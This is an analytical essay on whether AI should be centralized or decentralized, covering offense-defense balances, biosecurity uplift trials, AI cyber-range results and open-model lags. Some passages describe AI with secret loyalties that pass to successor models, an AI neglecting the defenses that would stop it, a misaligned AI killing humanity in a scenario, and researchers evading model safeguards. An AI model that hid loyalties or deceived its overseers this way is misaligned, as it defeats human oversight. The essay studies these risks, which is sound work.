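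Someone would have to be able to impose the pause, so a decentralizer who accepts Buterin's answer has to accept at least one central means of slowing AI.

### What would have to be true

Two premises of the case for decentralizing are in tension. One is that restrictions on AI will soon fail, and the other is that someone could use AI to hold power forever. Both could be true, since a government might control its own citizens while failing to stop foreign developers. But a person who is sure that restrictions will fail has less reason to fear a permanent monopoly. The three positions rely on these beliefs to different degrees.

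| Belief | Those who doubt catastrophe | Those who fear the remedy more | Those who think dispersal is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is unlikely to escape human control | Needed to justify open models | Not needed | Not needed if defenses also work against AI |
| Central control could become a lasting tyranny | Not needed | Needed | Strengthens the case |
| Restrictions on access will soon fail | Needed for the claim that nonproliferation is brittle | Not needed; restrictions that last may be worse | Strengthens the case |
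| Defenders can keep misuse tolerable | Needed | Needed unless tyranny would be worse than the misuse | Needed |
| There is time to build better defenses | Needed | Not needed if tyranny would be worse | Needed, unless a pause provides the time |
| Independent actors will catch mistakes that one authority would miss | Strengthens the case | Strengthens the case | Needed |

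## Whether defense can keep up with attack

MIRI's treaty and the nonproliferation plan from Hendrycks and colleagues both assume that defenders will fall behind attackers. Most people who favor decentralizing assume that defenders can keep up. This is a crux for many people on both sides, and researchers can test parts of it.

### What the balance measures

The offense-defense balance compares the cost of doing harm with a technology to the cost of preventing or limiting that harm. Political scientists first applied the idea to invasions. On one classic definition, if a state must spend $3 million to conquer a neighbor that spends $1 million on defense, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this definition assumes the ratio is the same at every level of spending, so that $6 million would be just enough to overcome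 $2 million. They argue that the ratio often changes as both sides spend more.

One general method is to write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. The function depends on the attacker's goal, the kind of conflict and who is involved, so there is no single balance between attack and defense for AI, or even for software.

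One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a system has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The attacker can then expect this many zero days:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of zero days an attacker can expect is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. If a system has 10 flaws and both sides make equal efforts, the attacker can expect 1.6 zero days when each side finds 2 flaws. The number rises to 2.5 when each finds 5, then falls to 1.6 when each finds 8 and to zero when each finds all 10. More investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops can eventually cover the whole border.

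The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, because defenders can't always cover everything. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, with a 50% chance of success. On average, 5 of 10 missiles get through, or 50 of 100, so doubling both missiles and interceptors doubles the damage. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, so their results don't show that biology resembles software.

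AI makes software flaws easier for everyone to find, which has the same effect as both sides investing more. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought either side could gain in the short run. Attackers might benefit first, but if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. In the long run, Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defenders to win if defenders could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

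The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but in practice somebody has to repair it. If both sides found 8 of the 10 flaws but the defender repaired only 2, the attacker would have 6.4 usable flaws under the same formula, instead of 1.6.

### Why the balance affects who should control AI

If attack is much cheaper than defense, each additional person with advanced AI adds a danger that nobody else can offset. Some people on online forums about AI risk argue that this makes concentrated power unavoidable. They expect advanced AI to make extremely destructive weapons cheap and the cost of training such AI to keep falling, so that the longer governments wait, the more people they will have to police and the less effective the policing will be. They conclude that the first governments to build superintelligence, probably those of the United States and China, should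 use their lead to keep offensive capabilities from everyone else.

In their examples, a country pays to defend against one threat and is still exposed to others. An attacker could release two pandemics at once and overwhelm a country that had prepared for one. A government could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on missile interceptors, and an enemy could deliver a bomb in a shipping container instead.

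They add that this concentration of power might be tolerable, because if AI made everyone's needs cheap to meet, rulers who cared even slightly about other people's welfare would give them good lives. This is the weakest step in the argument, since the pluralists object to having even a kind master.

If defense takes fewer resources than attack, the misuse argument for central control fails, because a central authority would have little misuse to prevent. Someone could still argue for central control on the basis of misalignment.

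Better defenses may not always help rival states. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one. In the worst case, they need expensive arsenals to deter each other, and their wars are large. Defensive technology could therefore leave them worse off if it only reduced a large offensive advantage to a moderate one.

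### Buterin's eighteen-fold cut

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in 2030, lets them spread silently, and then kills almost everyone. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that the scenario gives one AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve.

Buterin describes three kinds of defense against airborne disease and guesses how much each might cut transmission. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut it by a factor of 4. Sensors that detect infection within hours, so that people can quarantine, might cut it by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune defenses of the airways might cut it by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold cut, and he puts the total at perhaps 10- to 20-fold. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, including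 measles.

A disease's basic reproduction number, or R0, is how many people one case infects on average when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if defenses push that number below 1. The usual figure for measles is 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to between 0.67 and 1, so Buterin's claim barely holds, with no margin at the top of the range. A 10-fold cut would leave measles spreading even at the bottom of the range.

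Estimates for particular places vary much more. Fu, Sbarra and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings*, used 172 antibody surveys from 57 countries and got median estimates from 0.93 to 147. Three-quarters were below 12, but 21 of the 172 were above 18, where an 18-fold cut would not be enough. The highest estimates are very uncertain, and the two above 50 came from surveys done before vaccination. Surveys since 2001 gave typical values around 5. Based on these estimates, Buterin's defenses would stop measles in most places if they worked as he hopes.

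Multiplying the three factors assumes that each defense works equally well on whatever transmission the others leave, but the defenses may overlap, preventing some of the same infections. Suppose one person with measles would infect 12 others, 9 in public and 3 at home. Cleaning the air in public buildings prevents all 9 public infections, a 4-fold cut. Quarantine alone prevents 8 of the same 9 and none at home, a 3-fold cut. Together they still leave the 3 infections at home, so the combined cut is 4-fold rather than 12-fold. The immune boost then reduces 3 to 2, and the disease keeps spreading. Real overlap would probably be less extreme, but multiplying the factors doesn't rule it out.

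The calculation also assumes that nearly everyone has all three defenses. The table shows what happens if each defense covers only some of the contacts through which the disease spreads, assuming the gaps are random.

| Share of contacts each defense reaches | Total cut | Measles with an R0 of 12 | Measles with an R0 of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 1.1 | 1.6 |
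| 80% | 7.3-fold | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 4.2 | 6.3 |

At 90% coverage, measles would spread again. A disease with an R0 of 5 would still die out at 80% coverage, but not at 50%. Gaps in coverage are also unlikely to be random. A poor district with no filters, sensors or immune boosts would have almost no protection from a local outbreak.

Keeping the reproduction number below 1 doesn't protect the people an attacker infects directly. At 0.67, each initial infection results in about three cases, including the first, so an attacker who directly infected a million people would cause about three million infections.

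Buterin responds to doubts about adoption by arguing that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, as *AI 2027* imagines, the second-strongest should be able to install filters and sensors in buildings. He doesn't claim that the defenses would prevent all harm, but he thinks a good chance that an attack would fail, even partly, would deter an AI that already had a lot to lose. That chance is less likely to deter a terrorist. He acknowledges that his biological defenses don't cover tiny killer drones or mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

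### Replies to Buterin

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong and replied in the comments. Buterin wants most defenses to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo agreed that armor is better when it is available, but said that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He would choose between the two approaches case by case, and thinks that with superintelligence the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful systems are trustworthy.

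The murder analogy is good evidence that armor is sometimes impractical. It is weaker evidence for central control, since many countries divide policing among local forces that answer to courts. It also leaves out Bostrom's main worry, a crime that society could not survive even once.

Kokotajlo accepted that a friendly AI could foil a biological attack by a hostile one. But he doubted that a friendly AI of similar power would exist, because he expected the leading companies to absorb or crush their competitors. He feared that even a rival six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought a six-month gap would matter less because building physical infrastructure takes years. Kokotajlo also warned that an AI could run impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it. Davidson suggested asking human experts to list the best projects themselves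 and treating it as a warning if the AI had left out an obvious one. Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about what the omission meant.

Buterin and Kokotajlo had a similar disagreement about persuasion. Buterin fears that an AI could talk people out of defending themselves. To help them resist, he would give each person a loyal AI that runs on their own device. He points to a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for scams and rumors. Since universal adoption would take too long in the *AI 2027* scenario, he would start with politicians, officials and key employees. Kokotajlo answered that in the scenario nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. This objection is strong if the persuader is a misaligned superintelligence, but much weaker if it is a human fraudster, because an ordinary assistant could help without being perfectly aligned.

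Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubts that people will build defenses in time even when they can. In the same discussion, he asked why nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that even after Covid, governments had not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in defenses. Yudkowsky said he hadn't read Buterin's essay, so he was criticizing a general hope rather than specific proposals. But his examples suggest that too few people would adopt those proposals for them to work.

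Kokotajlo and Buterin agreed on more than their scenarios suggest. Kokotajlo accepted that longer timelines leave more room for defenses, that blanket hostility to open models becomes riskier if Buterin is right, and that building one dominant AI isn't the only way forward. He still believes that offense generally beats defense in AI, and he wants international coordination that could work even if it does.

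### How well AI can attack

Buterin expects defense to win in software eventually. If everyone has AI good at finding flaws, developers can use it to fix their programs before release. In the short run, he says, attackers could find many flaws if they alone had the best tool. He admits he is more optimistic than most security experts. One trend he cites, a long decline in errors per thousand lines of code, came from a survey compiled by an AI research tool, so it is not strong evidence.

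AISI, the British government institute, tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges then in use, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts.

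AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and neither people nor AI systems were responding to the attack. One important protection was also off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to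 Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

These tests show rapid progress in attack, but not whether attackers are ahead of defenders, because nobody was actively defending. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that an attacker may need only one serious flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. But it also notes that an attack usually takes several steps, and defenders have a chance to notice each one.

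Contests in which AI agents attack and defend at the same time come closer to measuring the balance. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that when a defense had to keep services running to count as successful, the difference between attackers' and defenders' success rates was not statistically significant. This is evidence against assuming that attackers always win, though it doesn't prove the two sides were equal, and the agents were much weaker than the models of late 2026.

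### What defenders did with early access

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview, began in April 2026 with about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reported that Mozilla, one of the participants, used the model to repair 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older model had found in a comparable scan.

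Repairs elsewhere have been much slower. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's public records by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. By early November, Anthropic counted 37,966 findings. Its public ledger contained 5,276 real, distinct findings, of which 217 had been fixed. Two months earlier, 202 had been fixed, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings to its total in that time, while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

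The ledger is incomplete, since Mozilla's repairs alone outnumber the fixes in it, but it shows where the work is being delayed. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws because it didn't have enough people to check them. When reports are sent out unchecked, volunteers have to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports, examined 34, and found that 19 of those were not security flaws. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

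Defenders also have to install a patch once it is written. Exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. In some cases, defenders now have only days after a flaw becomes public, and the NCSC advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reported that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the near term because organizations designed their patching routines for a slower pace.

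The head start is getting shorter. AISI found that open-weight models now match the cyber abilities that closed models had four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October, Anthropic replaced its separate access programs with three tiers to reach more defenders, but Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still see fixing bugs as the main bottleneck.

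Wider access will help some defenders more than others. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) draws attention to organizations with little money and old systems, which face stronger attackers but can't use AI defenses. Firefox may become very hard to attack while a small hospital running ten-year-old software becomes easier to attack, a difference that an average would hide.

### The balance in each domain

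In software, attackers probably have the advantage during the transition because AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. The long-run outlook favors defenders, at least well-funded organizations that can check code before releasing it. This supports giving defenders early access and paying for repairs at places such as hospitals, but it is a poor argument for permanent central control because the attackers' advantage may be temporary. The most useful measurement would compare how long organizations take to install a repair with how long attackers take to exploit the flaw, separately for large and small companies. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also suggests measuring how often different AI tools find the same flaws and whether developers are removing flaws faster than they add them. AISI could test the balance more directly by putting capable human and AI defenders into its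 cyber ranges.

Biology gives centralizers a stronger case. A pathogen can spread around the world in weeks, while equipping buildings to resist one takes years, so attackers would have the advantage until that work was finished. In the long run, clean air and fast testing might stop most natural airborne diseases, but nobody knows whether they would stop an engineered one. This is a good reason to restrict the few AI capabilities that would help someone make a pandemic weapon, and it doesn't require central control of AI in general. Researchers could test Buterin's defenses by installing them across whole towns, separately and together, and measuring how much less people infect one another. That would show whether the reductions multiply when the defenses are combined, and how many people keep using them when there is no emergency.

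Neither side of this exchange offered much evidence about persuasion. Over the next few years, personal AI assistants could plausibly protect people from fraud and propaganda. In the long run, their value against a superhuman persuader depends on whether anyone can build a loyal AI of nearly equal ability. Researchers could test the near-term question by exposing volunteers to a persuasive AI, giving half of them a weaker AI adviser, and measuring how much the adviser helps as the gap in ability between the two systems grows.

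## Misuse by many compared with abuse by a few

People who agree that attackers have the advantage in biology can still disagree about whether to restrict AI, because someone has to enforce the restrictions. Some worry more that one of the many people who could download a dangerous model will misuse it, while others worry more that the few who control access will abuse that power. Who is right depends partly on which risk is larger.

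### A simple calculation

Suppose N people have access to a dangerous AI system, and each has a chance p of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a million users each have a one-in-a-million chance of misusing the system, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. If only three people or organizations control the system, and each has a 5% chance per year of using it to seize power, the chance that at least one does in a given year is 14%. These numbers are illustrative. In this example, each controller is 50,000 times more likely to misuse the system than each user, but the users are the larger risk because there are so many of them.

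Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result.

| Assumptions | Yearly chance of a misuse catastrophe | Yearly chance of a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| A million users at one in a million; three controllers at 5% | 63% | 14% |
| Each user is ten times less dangerous | 10% | 14% |
| Only 10,000 people have access | 1% | 14% |
| Each controller has a 1% chance | 63% | 3% |
| One controller with a 20% chance | 63% | 20% |

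The two risks are equal when each user's chance is about one in 6.5 million. Nobody can measure a chance that small directly, but breaking it into parts helps. For example, one user in 10,000 might want to kill a great many people, one in 20 of those might be able to do it with AI's help, and one in 5 of those might get past the police and other defenses. Multiplying these gives a chance of one in a million per user. AI mostly changes the second part, whether someone who wants to kill is able to. Restricting access reduces the number of users, but it reduces the risk by the same proportion only if the people who lose access are as dangerous as the people who keep it. If the dangerous ones can steal the model or use a foreign copy, restricting access reduces the risk much less.

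The formula also assumes that users' chances of success are unrelated, but they all depend on what AI can do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI can get amateurs past the hardest steps, which makes p one in a million, and a 50% chance that it can't, which makes p practically zero. The chance of a catastrophe over ten years is then about 50%. Averaging the two possibilities and putting one in 2 million into the formula would give more than 99%.

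Controllers also affect one another's chances of seizing power. If three rivals watch each other, each might have a 5% chance, while a sole controller with nobody watching might have a 20% chance. Having three controllers would then be safer, but if a sole controller's chance were also 5%, having only one would be. Centralizers and decentralizers often disagree about how much rivals reduce each other's chances of seizing power.

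### Severity and duration

A seizure of power might do less harm each year than a pandemic but last much longer. Suppose a misuse catastrophe does 100 units of harm a year for two years, and a seizure of power does 20 units a year for as long as it lasts. On the starting assumptions, users cause an average of one catastrophe a year and controllers cause an average of 0.15 seizures. One year of open access therefore leads to an average of 200 units of harm, and one year of concentrated control leads to an average of 3 units for every year the new rulers stay in power. The two harms are equal if the rulers stay for about 67 years, or just under 7 years if each user is a tenth as dangerous.

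The answer therefore depends mostly on how dangerous the average user is and how long a seizure of power would last, since reasonable guesses about either can differ by a factor of ten or more. The number of controllers matters less, because doubling it from three to six raises the yearly chance of a seizure only from 14% to 26%. The comparison changes completely if a single misuser could cause human extinction, which would also be permanent.

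### What AI does for novices

The best evidence on amateurs is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory. They used a harmless virus to attempt tasks like those involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. 77 of them could use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

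The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

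Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of the group got through each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose a million users each had a one-in-10-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year without AI. Multiplying each person's chance by 1.4 would raise the total yearly risk from 10% to 13%, and multiplying it by 2.62 would raise it to 23%.

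About one novice in 15 completed the core tasks with the internet but no AI, so lack of know-how stops most amateurs but not all. However, the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, and nobody was trying to catch them.

The trial is a poor guide to current models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI. They found that the AI had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models are more accurate. Wrong advice therefore caused some of the novices' failures, and better models could prevent them. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills,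 so inexperience is weak protection.

### What AI does for experts

AI seems to help trained scientists more. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's safety tests, described an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three teams included specialists in plant disease, but two of the other three teams outscored all of them. The graders estimated that producing such plans without AI would have taken 40 to 95 working days.

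In September, the system card for Mythos 5.1 reported a similar exercise with five biologists. According to Anthropic, the specialists did slightly better this time, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. With so few teams, the difference between the two exercises could easily be chance. Both exercises also tested people on a defensive task, which may not predict how well AI would help them attack.

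Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably help a well-funded expert team develop a new biological weapon faster and with a better chance of success, but that it couldn't replace most kinds of world-class expertise. Five teams used Mythos 5 to plan catastrophic attacks, and every plan had critical gaps. Mythos 5.1 still made mistakes, such as getting quantities wrong by a factor of ten, and users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of them.

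*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace those specialists. But it criticized Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts and for not asking outsiders to check its conclusion.

Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, says AI amplifies existing expertise rather than removing the need for it. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian article based on Guardian reporting, quotes her alongside five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September. In each case, researchers had tried to use Anthropic's Claude models for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins, and some had found ways around the safeguards. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so it is hard to know what these researchers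 intended.

If Lentzos is right, the calculation should use fewer people and a higher chance for each. Suppose 20,000 people have the right training, and each has a one-in-20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year would again be 63%. Checking the credentials of 20,000 people is much easier than policing millions.

But a trained person can pass a credential check and still be dangerous. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Credential checks also do little to stop scientists who work for a hostile state. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that tried hard would have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

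### How a few people could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group take over a country.

Leaders could use AI to replace the people whose cooperation they need, including soldiers. AI soldiers built to obey would not refuse orders, whereas human troops did during the August 1991 coup attempt in the Soviet Union. The plotters included the heads of the army and the KGB, but the coup collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

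A developer could also supply an army with AI that had a secret loyalty that did not show in tests or everyday use. If AI systems also did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

The third route is exclusive access. A few people inside a company or government might have AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. They could use it to gain power step by step, and their opponents would have no comparable AI to help them notice or respond.

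Each of these routes requires AI that is more capable or more trusted than today's. Armies still consist mostly of people, and a secret loyalty would have to survive testing and further training. These obstacles are a good reason to think the risk is low this year, but not that it will stay low. The 5% in the calculation is not based on data.

Keeping a model from the public leaves fewer people who could misuse it, but gives those with access an advantage over everyone else. Forethought expects a merger of Western AI projects to have both effects, because it would leave thieves fewer targets and remove the pressure to sell the best systems. The merged project would also probably work more closely with the White House, since a president has time for only a limited number of projects. Forethought says it is unclear which of the resulting risks is larger.

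Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that avoid some of this conflict. They want outsiders to audit AI systems for secret loyalties, developers to share their best systems with several independent institutions, and governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. Sharing a model with 30 institutions would greatly reduce its developer's advantage over them, with much less risk of misuse than giving it to a million people.

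### What states and non-state groups have done

Decentralizers often point out that governments have killed far more people than terrorists have. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. The Global Terrorism Database records several hundred thousand deaths from terrorism since 1970. The two counts cover different periods, but the gap is much too large for that to explain it.

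Historians dispute Rummel's figures. He blamed Stalin for about 43 million deaths. The historian Timothy Snyder, using archives opened after the Soviet Union fell, estimated that Stalin's government deliberately killed about 6 million people, or about 9 million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps. Researchers also disagree about whether to count famines. Estimates of deaths in China's famine of 1959 to 1961 range from about 15 million to 55 million. Rummel at first left that famine out, but later counted it as mass murder. Even if his total was ten times too high, governments would still have killed many times more people than terrorists have.

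The line between states and other groups is not always clear. In the 1850s, a Chinese religious movement started the Taiping Rebellion, in which perhaps 20 to 30 million people died. But the movement raised armies and ruled territory during the rebellion, and government forces did much of the killing.

These figures are good evidence that people with concentrated power can do enormous harm, but they don't tell us much about future misuse, because terrorists have rarely had the means to kill millions. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed. It then released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Its members were willing to kill many more, and competent AI advice might have helped them do so.

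The record also comes from a world with many rival states, a fact both sides can cite in their favor. Rivals ended some of the worst regimes, as when the Allies defeated Nazi Germany and Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge. A government with a monopoly on advanced AI might face no such rival. But competition between states also led to two world wars, which a single authority might have prevented.

### How experts rank the two dangers

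Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to judge 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The category closest to misuse by many was "weapons and cyberattacks", and the closest to abuse by a few was "power centralization".

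| Experts' judgments | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralization |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe within five years if current practices continue | 21% (95% interval: 15% to 28%) | 18% (95% interval: 12% to 25%) |
| The same chance with practical, cost-effective safeguards | 12% | 11% |
| Experts who put it among their top three concerns | 27% | 24% |

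Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first among the experts' top concerns, and power centralization ranked second. The gap is too small to show whether the experts worry more about misuse by many or abuse by a few, especially since neither category matches those dangers. The first includes governments' own weapons programs, and the second includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

The severity scale may also understate abuse by a few. The scale defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The five-year limit also leaves out most of the harm from a regime that lasts for generations.

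The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. The experts volunteered for the study, and each estimated probabilities only for risks in their own field, which they may take more seriously than outsiders do. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though one of them defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths.

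### Evidence that should change people's minds

A decentralizer should worry more about misuse if a new trial found that novices with 2026 models completed the core laboratory tasks several times as often as novices without them. This evidence would be stronger if participants also had to find their own materials and set up their own laboratory. If a large trial found no difference, centralizers would have less reason to restrict what the general public can use, though they might still want to vet experts.

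A centralizer should worry more about abuse if independent auditors failed to find secret loyalties that researchers had planted in test models. A centralizer should also worry more if an army deployed AI weapons that would follow a leader's unlawful orders, or if a government kept the best models for itself and hid what they could do from its legislature and courts. Someone who fears abuse should be more comfortable with restrictions if auditors reliably found planted loyalties, and if several institutions that don't answer to the same person had access to the strongest models.

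If criminals stole a restricted model, both sides should think less of restrictions, because the public would be exposed to misuse anyway and would still depend on the few organizations allowed to use the model.

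## Which mistake is harder to undo: open release or entrenched control

A seizure of power can do more harm than frequent misuse if it lasts long enough, and each side says the other's mistake would be harder to undo. Centralizers point out that nobody can recall a published model, while decentralizers reply that rulers protected by AI might never lose power. If only one of these mistakes were permanent, that would be a strong reason to risk the other.

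### What a release makes permanent

AISI says that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The developer loses control of every copy, and users can often remove the safeguards easily.

An open release permanently gives up control of a model, but the resulting danger may not last. Users can improve the model with further training and better tools, but otherwise it stays the same while newer models and defenses overtake it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) adds that releasing a model does not by itself spread its capabilities on a large scale. Running it at scale takes specialized chips that most people can't afford, so governments could still police the heaviest users.

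That helps less against a small group with one target. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less earlier. Attacks are also getting cheap. The testing company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks, and each attempt with an open DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

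### How much time withholding buys

If open models would soon match a closed model anyway, publishing its weights only makes the danger arrive sooner. Researchers estimate how far open models lag behind by finding the first closed model that was as good as today's best open one and measuring the time between their releases.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the lag between open and closed models with an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different general index. AISI tested only hacking, as did Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defense researcher, compared Chinese and American models on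 public tests and on private ones whose questions the developers had not seen.

| Measure | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Edwards and Emberson) | May 2026 | 4 months on average since January |
| General ability, best Chinese open model (Raschka) | November 2026 | 64 days at release |
| General ability, best American open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 175 days at release |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
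| Hacking (Lee and Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models on public tests (Tveit Ihle) | First half of 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Chinese models on private tests (Tveit Ihle) | First half of 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

The private tests suggest that the usual estimates are too short, perhaps because developers train their models, intentionally or not, to do well on public tests. Raschka adds that companies may have had equally good models before they released any. AISI's range combines two results for the open model GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. AISI considers the second figure weaker evidence because it had fewer long tests.

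The gap can be even wider on the hardest real-world tasks. The security company Hacktron gave five models a working attack on PHP, the programming language behind most websites, and asked them to adapt it to a well-configured server. According to Hacktron's *php2shell*, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in about six. GLM-5.3 had not succeeded after more than 20 hours, and two other open models never got past the first step. But this was one task, and Vals found a narrower gap, with the DeepSeek model meeting 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model meeting 81%.

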